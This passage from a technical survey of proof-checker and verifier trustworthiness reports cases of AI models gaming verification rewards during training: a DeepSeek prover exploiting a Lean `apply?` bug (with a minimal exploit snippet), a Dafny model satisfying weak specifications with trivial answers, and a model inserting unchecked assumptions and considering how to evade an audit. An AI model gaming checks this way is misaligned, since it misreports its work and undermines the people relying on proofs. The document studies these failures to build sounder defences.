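Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record of answers and verdicts alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting it requires some outside information about correctness. Formal proofs have an advantage because a stricter checker or a second kernel can supply some of that information without human labour.

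Experiments with deliberately flawed checkers support part of this argument. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested checkers with common programming mistakes, such as accepting a mathematical answer if the right number appeared anywhere in the response. A simple search given only the checker's verdicts found an accepted wrong answer within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics, and in 98 of 100 for a checker of structured commands to software tools. But the mathematics checker accepted about 83% of the wrong answers in the tests, so this is weak evidence about a checker that fails once in a million attempts.

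Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions by citing the facts behind them. They could calculate the true quality of every explanation, but trained the model on the verdicts of worse checkers. One checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so the model learned to cite too many, for example eight where three mattered. That checker's average score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the model was trained on the true score instead, the true score rose to about 0.87.

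Other flawed checkers did no harm because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Whether an error matters therefore depends on what it rewards. A timeout that rejects a valid proof wastes a chance to learn, while a soundness bug that the model can find rewards invalid proofs. Arunkumar and colleagues describe verifiers in mathematics as exact, which is nearly true of the kernels but was not true of the check DeepSeek used.

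### The DeepSeek-Prover case

In April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that their largest model had solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. A much smaller version solved 13 that the large one had missed. They presented this as an unexpected skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and noted that it often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number.

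Lean users were suspicious within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion of the results, Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in the appendix used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing. `apply?` searches Lean's library for useful lemmas and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, the tactic fills the gap with `sorry`, and Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete.

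Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the trick to a few lines. Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, processed this version without an error or a warning:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Two faults had to combine. When `apply?` filled the gap, it marked the `sorry` as already reported to the user, although it had not been. The second line then caused an error by introducing a universe level that does not appear in the theorem's statement. Lean hid the error message because it contained the marked `sorry`, a rule meant to avoid reporting the same problem twice. The error also made Lean stop processing the theorem before it warned about `sorry`, added the theorem to its records, or sent it to the kernel.

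In DeepSeek's proofs, `Cardinal.toNat` could supply the stray universe level. In at least two of the Putnam proofs, its use was half of an exploit, though it looked like a mathematical technique.

The editor showed no errors, the project built successfully, and lean4checker passed it because there was no theorem to check. The `#print axioms` command would have revealed the problem by giving an error that the theorem did not exist. Lean 4.13.0 had already removed this version of the fault, apparently as a side effect of another change. Zhu found a variant that still worked in current versions, and the developers fixed it two days later.

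The damage to DeepSeek's results seems to have been limited. Rute counted at least three bad proofs, two from the Putnam set and one from miniF2F, a set of competition problems. Only one file in DeepSeek's released miniF2F solutions contained `apply?`. Rute judged in *What are all the checks in Mathlib* (2025) that DeepSeek's paper needed a major correction but that its results mostly held. The small model's 13 extra Putnam solutions are the most doubtful, since the skill they supposedly showed was the use of `apply?` and `Cardinal.toNat`.

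Rute at first called the fault a soundness bug, and Patrick Massot objected that the term applies only to the kernel. Massot was right, since the kernel never accepted the "theorem" and nobody could have used it in another proof. In training, though, the program that assigned rewards was the checker that mattered, and according to Rute it relied on Lean's messages. The trusted base of a training run includes everything between the model's text and the reward, so replacing Lean's kernel with a 400-line one would not have helped.

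In the same discussion, Rute recalled an earlier such case, in which researchers working on an older model, Graph2Tac, ran into an axiom of False that they had not taken care to exclude.

### Changed, assumed and weak specifications

Specification gaming means getting a proof accepted by changing or assuming what was to be proved, even though the checker works correctly. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line makes `+` on natural numbers mean multiplication, and the second proves "1 + 0 = 0", which the kernel correctly checked as 1 times 0 is 0. The build, lean4checker and `#print axioms` showed no problem, and printing the theorem still displayed "1 + 0 = 0".

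A model can also collect rewards without changing anything if the specification it receives is weak. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on Dafny versions of programming exercises. Its average score on unseen exercises rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where a verified program earned 1 and one that merely compiled earned a little. Tan then looked at the answers to five of the exercises and found that several of the specifications barely constrained the program. One, for a problem about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero:

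```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model returned 0, which is a valid solution to the formal problem but useless for the real one. The specification of `Max` has a milder form of the same weakness, since it allows |a| + |b|. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

Tan used a language model to filter out unfaithful, leaky and trivial tasks from a larger collection, which left 1,149 of 2,334. On these, the average score peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The harder tasks probably explain part of the difference. Five exercises are too few to show how much of the original rise came from weak specifications, but no improvement to Dafny, Boogie or Z3 would have stopped the model from returning 0.

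### An audit that outranks the verifier

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward designed to discourage specification gaming in Dafny and Nagini, a verifier for Python. An audit runs on every submission and can overrule the verifier. The first part extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, ignoring differences in layout and comments. The second looks for ways of skipping a proof, such as `assume`, axioms and instructions not to verify part of the program, and allows only those that the task's author had already included.

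The score combines the audit with a measure of partial progress, written Ω, which is the weighted share of the task's proof obligations that the program meets:

```
score = Ω  − 1 if the specification has changed
           − 3 if the program skips a proof
           + 2 if it verifies honestly
```

The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, so adding a trivially true loop invariant earns nothing. The weights put the possible outcomes in this order:

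| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, honest proof | 2 to 3 |
| Partial, honest proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after a change to the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Skipped proof | −2 or lower |

At the start of training on Dafny programs, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model (35 billion parameters), the rate fell to almost zero. On the harder Python tasks, where the model had to write both code and proof, the failure rate ended at 0.4%.

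The early figures overstate deliberate cheating. In one published episode, the model replaced a `for` loop with a `while` loop in code it was supposed to leave alone, and the audit rejected it. Two turns later it submitted an almost empty program, probably by mistake. Dafny accepted this because a program with no specification has nothing to prove, but the audit scored it −0.6. The model then restored the original program and proved it properly.

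Another episode is a real example of h = 0. The task asked for a method that returns a whole number whose square lies strictly between two given values, then called it with 4 and 8, for which no such number exists. The model worked this out and inserted an unchecked assumption, and Dafny reported success. The solution would have earned a full reward, but the audit reduced its score to −3. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

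The first half of the audit compares specifications, which requires only the original. The second half searches for forbidden constructs and is weaker because it misses any that its designers did not list. Ma and colleagues inspect the submitted program rather than the model's reasoning, partly because earlier research had found that punishing models for reasoning about cheating teaches them to hide it.

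The largest model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on unseen Dafny programming tasks and from 17.2% to 36.6% on Verus tasks, which it had never trained on. An exploit specific to Dafny would not have worked in Verus, so the model had evidently learned something about proving. Training with a simpler reward of 1 or 0 reached 71.0% on the Dafny tasks. That training also rewarded only honest proofs, so the comparison shows the value of partial credit but does not measure how much cheating would have grown without the audit.

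### Do fewer lines hold fewer bugs?

No model in these training runs needed a soundness bug in a kernel or solver to pass. DeepSeek's model got past a faulty front end and a careless check, Tan's satisfied weak specifications, and the one in Ma's experiment assumed what it could not prove. These cases do not easily support the argument that model-written proofs call for a small trusted base, though some of that argument's premises hold up better than others.

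The simplest premise is that less code has fewer bugs, which is hard to dispute when the difference in size is large. Boogie has about 75 times as many lines as HOL Light's kernel, so the kernel would need about 75 times as many bugs per line to contain the same number. The premise is close to useless for checkers of similar size, as the March 2026 searches of nanoda and Lean's official kernel showed.

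Line counts also leave out the external code a kernel calls. Lean's kernel needs little code to pass a multiplication to the GMP arithmetic library, but any part of GMP's calculation can then affect whether the kernel accepts a proof.

### Bugs that a search can reach

Critics of line counting are right that the part of the checker an author can influence matters more than its total length, because a bug adds to e only if the author can trigger it. Z3 contains a lot of code for strings and floating-point numbers that a proof about `Max` never uses. But an author who chooses the program, annotations and lemmas can make Z3 run much of that code.

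In Lean too, what a model can access can matter more than the size of the trusted computing base. A training system that blocked metaprograms and other specially constructed input would keep a model from exploiting the kernel bugs of summer 2026, without changing the kernel. That restriction would not have stopped DeepSeek's model, which used only ordinary tactics.

Years of use remove the bugs that ordinary users run into. This is the basis for the other common objection, that old, heavily used code is safer than new code, whatever its length. But use is less effective against bugs that only strange input can trigger, and a model making millions of attempts produces plenty of strange input. Examples are the six-year-old Z3 bugs that Once4All found and the soundness bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 missed in Lean's kernel.

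An older kernel still deserves somewhat more trust, because a new one has had little testing of any kind. The most useful thing to know about a checker is probably how hard people have tried to break it with the strongest available models since its last major change. A short checker has an advantage because it needs fewer changes and each search for flaws can cover more of it.

### Auditing, rewriting and proving small code

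The best argument for a small checker is that people can read it, write a second version or prove it correct, which they cannot do with a large one. This matters more as proofs get longer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Ilunga, so nobody will make up for a doubtful checker by reading the proof.

Size is only one of the conditions. Rute argued in May 2025 that Lean needed an official tool for comparing a proof with a trusted statement, and a specification clear enough for others to write their own versions. Comparator is now that tool, and Lean's stable format for exported proofs made it practical to write dozens of kernels. Dafny's translator doubles as the definition of the language, so anyone writing an independent version would first have to write down that definition, even if the translator were short.

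Since strict checkers such as comparator are slow, a company could train with a fast check and keep the strict one for the final proofs. That would keep false theorems from reaching anyone, but the model would still learn whatever exploits the fast check allowed. The creator of SafeVerify, who writes as GasStationManager, made this point about DeepSeek in the discussion of Rute's proposal, arguing that a better checker would have given the model a reason to learn real proofs of the same problems.

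### When gaming the specification is easier

The strongest evidence against putting kernel size first is that models have easier ways to pass than exploiting a kernel bug. Suppose a model games the specification in one attempt in 1,000 and triggers a soundness bug in one in a million. Removing every soundness bug would reduce the combined rate of these false passes by only about 0.1%. A developer in that position should compare specifications and ban unproved assumptions before worrying about the kernel.

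If those defences reduce specification gaming to one attempt in 100 million, soundness bugs then account for 99% of the invalid proofs that still pass. For a theorem that the model can prove only once in 10 million attempts, the first accepted proof is still about 91% likely to be invalid, and further work on guarding the specification will hardly change that. A sounder checker that lowered e to one in 100 million would reduce the figure to about 9%.

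## Proving a verifier's front end correct, once or for each run

Proving a verifier's front end correct can make the verifier sounder without replacing its solver. The theorem is roughly the same for every tool: if the verification condition is true, the program meets its specification. A front end that omits a check can produce a true condition for an incorrect program, in which case the theorem is false and cannot be proved.

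Researchers have tried three ways to get this proof. They can prove the generator correct once, for all programs. They can leave the generator unproved and make it output a proof about each run, which is called translation validation. Or they can write the generator as a tactic inside a proof assistant, so that the kernel checks the link between the program and its conditions. With φ for the verification condition, the results look like this:

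```
Proved once      for every program p:    vcg(p) is true  ⇒  p is correct
Proved per run   for one p and its φ:    φ is true  ⇒  p is correct
Tactic           for one p:              p is correct, with φ as the goals left to prove
```

### Certifying a run of Boogie

Proving Boogie itself correct is impractical because it is written in C#, which lacks a full formal definition. Rewriting it inside a proof assistant would take away its developers' choice of language and make it harder to connect to compilers and editors. Parthasarathy and colleagues instead changed fewer than 250 lines of Boogie so that each successful run also produces a proof in Isabelle. Isabelle receives the program as it stood before and after each main phase, but not Boogie's code, and checks that if the later version is correct, so is the earlier one.

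"Correct" here means that no execution violates an assertion. A procedure that loops forever therefore counts as correct.

The certificate covers three phases.

1. **Removing loops.** The certificate has to show that any failure in the original loop also appears in Boogie's loop-free version. A failing execution is always finite, even if others run forever, so the proof can use induction on the number of steps left. It also has to show that the loop changes only the variables to which Boogie gave arbitrary values. If Boogie left i off that list, as in the earlier example that "proved" `sum == 0`, this step would fail and there would be no certificate.
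2. **Replacing assignments.** When `m := a` becomes `assume m1 == a`, the fresh copy m1 can have any value at the start, so one original execution corresponds to many new ones, and the `assume` discards most of them. The proof cannot pick the surviving execution in advance, because it may depend on arbitrary choices still to come. It tracks the whole set of matching states instead, and shows that the set never becomes empty. This works only if no `assume` restricts a copy that an earlier one has already restricted, which rules out the bug in which Boogie reuses m1.
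3. **Building the formula.** To get from the verification condition to the weakest precondition, the certificate proves that the background axioms hold, using the model of Boogie's type encoding mentioned earlier. It then works through the program block by block. If a block's precondition is true, the block does not fail, and the precondition of every block that can follow is true as well.

Chaining the three results gives the theorem for that run. Checking one run can also be easier than proving the algorithm correct. Boogie has to find the loops in a graph of jumps, and proving that code correct would take a good deal of graph theory. The certificate needs none, because the induction fails if Boogie has picked the wrong starting point for a loop.

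The certificates cover only part of Boogie. They start after Boogie has parsed the program, replaced procedure calls with their specifications and converted the code into a graph. They also assume that the solver's verdict is correct, and somebody has to check that the formula in the certificate is the one the solver proved.

### From Viper to Boogie

Certifying Boogie does not help if the translation into Boogie is wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues, 2024) addresses the translation from Viper, a common target language for verifiers of Go, Rust, Python and Java programs.

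In Viper, code needs some permission to a memory location to read it and full permission to write to it. A method call gives up the permissions in the method's precondition and gains those in its postcondition. Boogie has neither a heap nor permissions, so the translator represents both as ordinary variables and adds checks around every access. In one example, three lines of Viper become 18 lines of Boogie, even in simplified form.

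The proof for each piece of code is a simulation. Suppose the Viper and Boogie programs start in matching states:

```
If the Viper code can finish in state s,
    the Boogie code can finish in some state that matches s.
If the Viper code can fail,
    the Boogie code can fail.
```

The second condition gives the result people want, which is that if the Boogie program cannot fail, neither can the Viper program. The first condition lets the proof continue to the next statement, and it also catches translations that discard too many executions. Laurel's mistake of encoding an early return as `assume false` would violate the first condition immediately, because the original program continues but the translated one has no corresponding execution.

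To save time, the translator checks that a method's precondition makes sense (for example, that it never divides by zero) once, where it translates that method, rather than at every call. The theorem for a single method therefore has two parts. If the Boogie procedure is correct, then the Viper method's specification makes sense, and the method itself is correct provided that every other specification in the program makes sense. Once Isabelle has checked this theorem for every method, it follows that if all the Boogie procedures are correct, then every specification makes sense and the whole program is correct.

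The heap was another obstacle because the translator stores it in a Boogie map that can hold values of any type, including another heap, and nobody had a formal model of such maps. The researchers replaced the map with a new type that has one function for reading and one for updating, then constructed a model in which both functions behave properly. They expect the same approach to work for Dafny, whose translator uses similar maps.

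| | Boogie to formula (2021) | Viper to Boogie (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs certified | 96 of 100 from Boogie's tests, and ten algorithms | 72 of 72 |
| Program size | 22 to 76 lines, for the ten algorithms | 54 lines on average, 414 at most |
| Size of Isabelle proof | 1,534 to 4,753 lines, for the ten algorithms | 2,217 lines on average |
| Time to check | 19 to 53 seconds, for the ten algorithms | 39 seconds on average, 4 minutes at most |
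| Main features missing | Maps, bitvectors | Loops, user-defined predicates, functions that read the heap |

These success rates overstate how well the method works in general, because the researchers chose programs that used only supported features or that they could rewrite by hand to do so. Of Boogie's four failures, one was a naming clash, one needed a more specific lemma, and two came from function calls that mix different representations of numbers or truth values. The lack of support for maps matters more than these failures, because Dafny represents its heap as a map, so the 2021 version could not have certified Dafny's ordinary output.

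The checking times seem fine to me. A minute is far too long to wait after every edit, but people need a certificate only for the version they intend to release or rely on.

The Viper proofs end at Boogie's internal syntax tree, so nobody has to trust Boogie's parser. The 2021 certificates begin only after Boogie has turned that tree into a graph. A single theorem from Viper program to formula would also require certifying that conversion.

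### Replaying VeriFast's reasoning in Rocq

The developers of VeriFast, a verifier for C and Rust with about 30,000 lines of code, have tried several kinds of proof. In *Featherweight VeriFast*, Vogels, Jacobs and Piessens (2015) proved in Rocq that a core part of VeriFast's method is sound, which left open whether the tool follows the method. In *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast*, Wils and Jacobs (2021) had VeriFast produce a Rocq proof for an individual run, showing that the C program is correct under the definition of C used by the verified compiler CompCert. In *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CH2O with VeriFast* (2023), they did the same for another definition of C, written by other researchers.

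The newest version handles Rust. *Foundational VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2026) calls its method hinted mirroring. VeriFast runs each function on symbols instead of actual values, and keeps a list of the pieces of memory that the function owns. When the function reads from address p, VeriFast looks through the list for a piece at that address, using an SMT solver to check whether the addresses match. It also uses the solver to check whether each branch of the program is possible, and abandons the impossible ones.

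A smaller copy of this procedure, written in Rocq, repeats the run without a solver. VeriFast gives it hints such as "use piece number 1" or "this branch is impossible". The copy follows the hints and leaves as goals the equalities and contradictions that the hints depend on. A short, fixed script of basic tactics proves these goals, and a wrong hint makes the proof fail. Jacobs proved once that the copy is sound, so the method combines a one-time proof about a small program with a record of each VeriFast run.

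Unlike the Boogie and Viper certificates, this one does not rely on the solver's verdict, but it is much less developed. The example program reverses a linked list using recursion. The Rocq copy doesn't yet support loops, structs or generic types. The basic tactics handle equality and simple logic, so programs that depend on arithmetic would presumably need stronger tactics.

The Rocq description of Rust also contains a known error. It treats every local variable as existing until the end of the function, though a variable declared in an inner block stops existing when that block ends. Reading such a variable afterwards through a leftover pointer is the kind of bug VeriFast is supposed to find. VeriFast has the same error, so the certificate would confirm its wrong verdict. Jacobs hopes to compare the description with independently written ones. Until then, a certificate protects well against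 coding errors in VeriFast, but little against an error about Rust's behavior that is in both VeriFast and the description.

### Proving a generator once

Nezamabadi and colleagues built a new condition generator for part of Dafny and proved it correct in the prover HOL4. They first defined what a Dafny program does by writing an interpreter in HOL4's logic. They then wrote weakest-precondition rules and proved them sound against the interpreter. Finally, they wrote the generator and proved that it produces only conditions the rules allow. Separating the rules from the generator lets them make the generator faster without changing the soundness proof for the rules, which is the harder of the two.

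Their main theorem is stronger than the one for Boogie because it includes termination. If each method's precondition implies the weakest precondition of its body, then every method started in a permitted state finishes and meets its postcondition.

The rules show how a proof forces a designer to get details right. Each statement has two target conditions, one for when execution carries on to the next statement and one for when the method returns:

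```
wp(skip)    =  the condition for carrying on
wp(return)  =  the condition for returning, i.e. the method's ensures clause
```

`skip` does nothing. If Laurel's `assume false` replaced the second rule, wp(return) would be "true", and the soundness proof could not succeed. The researchers also discovered some necessary checks only when a proof got stuck without them. For example, the assignment rule must check that the variables on the left are all different.

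They also verified a compiler from the same part of Dafny to CakeML, which has its own verified compiler. The Dafny compiler's theorem applies only to programs that finish without an error, and the generator's theorem establishes that condition. For McCarthy's 91 function, the two theorems together give a HOL4 theorem that the compiled CakeML function returns the right value for every n. Dafny's own parser produced the input, but a parsing mistake could not make this theorem false, because the theorem describes the compiled function directly.

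The tool still lacks the automation that attracts people to Dafny. The researchers proved the verification conditions by hand for the 91 function and for a method that swaps two array elements. They did not attempt the conditions for linear search or the loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, because manual proof "does not scale well". They plan to connect the generator to SMT solvers. The language is also small, with integers, strings, arrays, loops and recursive methods, but no classes, traits or user-defined data types. Many of Dafny's recent soundness fixes involved features that this version does not have yet.

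Why3, another verification platform, sends its conditions to many different provers. In *A Formalization of Core Why3 in Coq*, Cohen and Johnson-Freyd (2024) defined the meaning of its logic in Rocq and proved two of its transformations sound. A transformation rewrites a formula into a simpler form that a solver can accept. It is sound if the original formula follows from all the outputs together, as when Why3 splits the goal A ∧ B into separate goals A and B. The work starts from formulas, so it does not cover the step that turns a program into formulas.

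A proof about Why3's logic is useful only if it applies to the tool people run. *A Formal Semantics and Verified Implementation of Why3*, the code that accompanies Cohen's later work, includes a script that copies the project's OCaml files into a modified version of Why3. This version matches Why3 as of February 2025, and EasyCrypt, a tool for cryptographic proofs, can run on it with some changes of its own. Cohen notes that the verified components rarely change, which makes them a sensible choice for a one-time proof.

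### Lean's vcgen

Lean has a condition generator called `vcgen` that works on programs written in Lean itself. According to the Lean Language Reference, version 4.34.0 lets authors write contracts and loop invariants much as they would in Dafny. In that syntax, `Max` would look roughly like this:

```
def maxOf (a b : Int) : Id Int
    ensures m => m ≥ a ∧ m ≥ b
  := do
  if a ≥ b then return a else return b
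```

`vcgen` goes through the program and looks up a proved theorem for each construct. The conditions that remain are ordinary Lean goals. Lean's automatic tactics solve many of them, and the author can prove the others by hand in the same definition. One example in the release notes doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, with the invariant that the running total is even. `vcgen` leaves the claim that the final total equals 2k for some whole number k, which the example proves in one line.

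Nobody has proved `vcgen` correct, and nobody needs to, because the kernel checks the complete proof. A bug fixed in version 4.34.0 let `vcgen` report success while leaving a hole in the proof when a branch of the program was unreachable, but the kernel rejected the result. In Dafny, a front end that reported success with an obligation still open would be unsound.

The developers can also change the generator as much as they like, because a mistake in it can only make a proof fail. For Lean 4.31.0 they wrote an experimental replacement from scratch, which the Lean Language Reference describes as more than 100 times faster on some artificial benchmarks. A rewrite of Boogie on that scale would probably make most of its certificate code useless. Lean's contract syntax was still experimental in 4.34.0, and the developers had scheduled a major `vcgen` release for the next version.

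### Loom and Velvet

`vcgen` is for Lean programs, while Loom is a Lean framework for building verifiers for other small languages. *Foundational Multi-Modal Program Verifiers* (Gladshtein, Pîrlea and colleagues, 2026) explains Loom with a toy language whose only data is a bank balance. The language's designer describes what a program can do, such as read and change the balance, and what an assertion is, in this case any statement about the balance. Loom then derives the weakest-precondition rules and a proof that they are sound. Its library already contains the components needed for common features such as exceptions, mutable state and loops that may not end.

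Take a program that withdraws an amount a from a balance b. Its specification is that the new balance plus a equals the old balance. The rules replace the new balance with b − a, which leaves this condition:

```
b = old balance   ⇒   (b − a) + a = old balance
```

One of Lean's standard tactics proves it, which gives an ordinary Lean proof term.

Velvet is a Dafny-style verifier built on Loom. Gladshtein, Pîrlea and colleagues (2026) use it to prove an integer square root method correct with a single command. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) gives a method that decides whether a number is not prime, for which solvers and Lean tactics proved 14 of the conditions automatically. A person can prove any remaining conditions in Lean or give them to an AI prover. That would be hard in Dafny, where an author can only add hints and try again when the solver fails to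 prove a condition. Models already write Velvet programs. *WybeCoder* (2026) includes a long prompt telling a language model to write a program in Velvet and prove it correct.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* concludes that Velvet "needs not be trusted". That is true of its condition generator, but the claim needs two qualifications. First, when an SMT solver proves a condition, Lean must either rebuild the solver's proof or accept the result without checking it. In *Loom discussion* (Tan, 2025), a user asked which of these Loom does, and Shreyas Srinivas, drawing on experience with a related tool, answered that both should be possible and that rebuilding would be slower. Second, Velvet's `method` and `while` are shorthand that Lean expands into ordinary definitions, and the theorem is about the expanded version. If the expansion mishandled a postcondition, Lean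 would correctly prove a different statement, so a careful reviewer should look at the theorem that Lean stores.

Gladshtein and colleagues also justify their design by noting that provers such as Lean and Rocq have small trusted cores that are "generally believed to be bug-free". They published this in January 2026, before the AI searches of the following months. Moving a verifier into Lean is still worthwhile, but a reviewer of model-written Velvet proofs needs comparator and a second kernel, as any other Lean user does.

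### What is left to trust, and what a change costs

These approaches all rely on a proof assistant's kernel and on a specification that expresses what people want. They differ in what else must be correct and in how much work each change to the verifier creates.

| Approach | What else has to be right | When the verifier changes |
|---|---|---|
| Boogie certificates | The definition of Boogie, its parser and early phases, the solver's verdict | A changed phase may need new proof tactics, and until then some runs get no certificate |
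| Viper certificates | The definitions of Viper and Boogie, Viper's parser, every step after the Boogie program | A new way of translating one operation may need only one new lemma |
| VeriFast certificates for Rust | The definition of Rust, the exported copy of the program and its specification | The Rocq copy needs any new feature too, with a new soundness proof |
| Verified generator for part of Dafny | The definition of Dafny, and the parser for any claim about the source code | Each new feature needs a new rule and proof, and official Dafny can move ahead |
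| Verified parts of Why3 | The definition of its logic, the step from program to formula, the solver's verdict | The proofs stand until somebody changes one of the verified parts |
| Lean's `vcgen` | The compiler and runtime, if people run the program | No proof about the generator to redo |
| Loom and Velvet | The same, plus any solver verdict accepted without a proof | Lean rechecks the soundness proofs when it builds the new version |

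The definition of the language is the hardest item to remove from the trusted base. It is much shorter than a verifier, and people can read it, run it on examples or compare it with a second version, but no proof can show that it matches how Rust or Dafny programmers understand the language. `vcgen` and Velvet mostly avoid this problem because their programs are Lean programs, whose meaning Lean's logic already fixes, so they cannot verify existing C or Rust code.

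If the final check includes a certificate, a model can't get a false proof accepted just by exploiting a bug in the front end, because Isabelle or Rocq must also accept the certificate. Dafny and Verus users don't have that option yet. Parthasarathy and colleagues say the method for Viper should extend to Dafny's translator, but they put that translator at 17,200 lines, twice the size of Viper's, and nobody appears to have published certificates for it. For Verus, the closest work is VerusBelt's soundness proof for the type system.

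## Replaying solver proofs inside a kernel

Dafny and Verus accept an "unsatisfiable" result from Z3 without checking it. The Boogie and Viper certificates also assume that the solver's verdict is right. Some solvers can also produce a proof that a formula has no solution. If a kernel or a small separate program checks that proof, a wrong "unsatisfiable" can no longer get a bad program accepted, and the solver is no longer part of the trusted base. That would remove a lot of code from the base, since *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, excluding comments and tests.

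### What the solver has to record

For `Max`, the solver receives this negated verification condition:

```
(a ≥ b ∧ ¬(a ≥ a ∧ a ≥ b))  ∨  (a < b ∧ ¬(b ≥ a ∧ b ≥ b))
```

It starts by simplifying. It replaces a ≥ a and b ≥ b with "true", ¬(a ≥ b) with a < b, and ¬(b ≥ a) with b < a. The left half now requires both a ≥ b and a < b, so the solver drops it. The right half leaves two facts, and the rest of the proof is short:

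```
1.  a < b                      input, simplified
2.  b < a                      input, simplified
3.  ¬(a < b) ∨ ¬(b < a)        theory lemma
4.  ¬(b < a)                   from 1 and 3
5.  contradiction              from 2 and 4
```

Lines 4 and 5 are pure logic. They would be valid whatever "a < b" and "b < a" meant. Line 3 is a theory lemma, a statement that is true because of arithmetic, and it needs its own justification. Suppose both inequalities hold, and add them:

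```
a < b   and   b < a   give   a + b < b + a
```

Suppose a solver derives a contradiction by adding a < b and b < a. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a Lean tactic that rebuilds such steps from a general theorem that a < b and c < d imply a + c < b + d. Substituting b for c and a for d gives a + b < b + a. The kernel only has to apply the theorem, reorder one sum so that both sides match, and use the fact that x < x is false.

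With more inequalities, the solver may have to multiply some of them before adding. It can record the multipliers so the checker doesn't have to find them. Such a record would have caught the finite-field bug in cvc5, where the solver reported that 2·w0 + w1 = 4 has no solution. To justify that result, the solver would have had to show that w0 and w1 were each 0 or 1, which it could not do.

The simplifications need a record too, because lines 1 and 2 don't appear in the original formula.

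Formulas with "for all" add one more kind of step. Shah and colleagues use a Verus function that finds an upper bound for the elements of a vector v. The loop invariant is that every element before position i is at most `ub`. To prove that one more pass preserves this, Verus asks the solver to refute the claim that some element up to and including position i exceeds the new bound. The refutation goes like this:

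1. Call that element's position j.
2. Apply the old invariant to j. If j < i, then v[j] is at most `ub`, which is at most the new bound.
3. Otherwise j = i, since j is a whole number with i ≤ j < i + 1. The new bound is at least v[i], so it is at least v[j].

Both cases contradict the claim. The record has to show that the solver applied the invariant to j. That substitution is easy to check, but finding the right substitutions is most of a solver's work on program verification. The full query for this small function has about 6,000 lines because of Verus's background axioms.

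### Separate checkers

Solvers write these records in a proof format, which defines the permitted kinds of step. The Alethe format grew out of the veriT solver and has 103 rules. It covers linear arithmetic, "for all" statements, and functions assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. cvc5's own format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), has more than 660 rules and also covers theories such as strings.

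Carcara checks Alethe proofs, and Ethos checks CPC proofs. Neither checker is verified, so each replaces the solver in the trusted base. The trusted base is still much smaller, because a checker of this kind usually has a few thousand lines.

Ethos reads CPC's rules from a separate file, so a wrong rule there could make it accept a bad proof. It also relies on GMP, the arithmetic library that Lean's kernel uses. cvc5's *Proof format* warns that CPC treats some operators differently from SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers. For example, CPC allows sums that mix integers and reals. A reviewer therefore has to ask Pollack's second question, what theorem the checker has checked, about the proof format as well.

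### Verified checkers

SMTCoq is a checker for solver proofs, written in Rocq's own language and proved in Rocq to accept only valid ones. Rocq runs it on the solver's output, and a "yes" establishes the theorem, just as `isPrime` did for 223. This adds nothing to Rocq's kernel. People can also convert SMTCoq into a standalone OCaml program, but then they have to trust the conversion.

The drawback is that any change to the proof format requires a new correctness proof. SMTCoq can check proofs from CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, but for veriT it supports only versions up to 2016.

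Lean's `bv_decide` applies the same idea to fixed-width integers, such as Rust's 64-bit numbers. It turns a statement about numbers into one about their bits, so addition becomes a circuit of simple logical operations. CaDiCaL, a solver for true-or-false variables, then looks for a counterexample. If there is none, it outputs a proof that lists, for each new clause, the earlier clauses that imply it. Lean's developers have verified both the translation into bits and the program that checks this proof, so nobody has to trust CaDiCaL.

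*The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that `bv_decide` solves 96% of a standard collection of such problems, compared with 99% for Bitwuzla, the best solver. However, Lean runs the checker by native evaluation, which adds Lean's compiler and runtime to the trusted base.

### Rebuilding every step

Isabelle's `smt` method and lean-smt, a tactic that Mohamed and colleagues built, use the solver's proof to construct their own, translating each step into ordinary inferences that the kernel checks.

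lean-smt supports about 200 of CPC's rules. For 163 of them there is a matching Lean theorem. Another 37 need a small tactic. The rule for adding inequalities is one of these, because it allows any mixture of <, ≤ and =, and of integers and reals, so the tactic has to pick from nine versions of the theorem above. The last five rules use verified programs, including one that can show that a + b and b + a are the same polynomial. Compiling that program made it up to 25 times faster on very large expressions, but accepting its compiled result would again be native evaluation.

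When lean-smt cannot translate a step, it leaves the step for the user to prove. It also handles a difference between the two logics, since SMT-LIB assumes that every type has at least one value and Lean allows empty types. The statement "some x equals itself" is therefore always true for the solver but false in Lean when the type is empty. If a proof depends on such a step, reconstruction fails unless Lean can establish that the type has a value.

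| Method | What a user has to trust in place of the solver |
|---|---|
| Alethe proof checked by Carcara | Carcara and the Alethe rules |
| CPC proof checked by Ethos | Ethos, GMP and the file of rules |
| SMTCoq inside Rocq | Rocq's kernel |
| SMTCoq as a separate program | The same, plus the conversion to OCaml and the OCaml compiler |
| `bv_decide` | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime |
| Isabelle's `smt` | Isabelle's kernel |
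| lean-smt | Lean's kernel |

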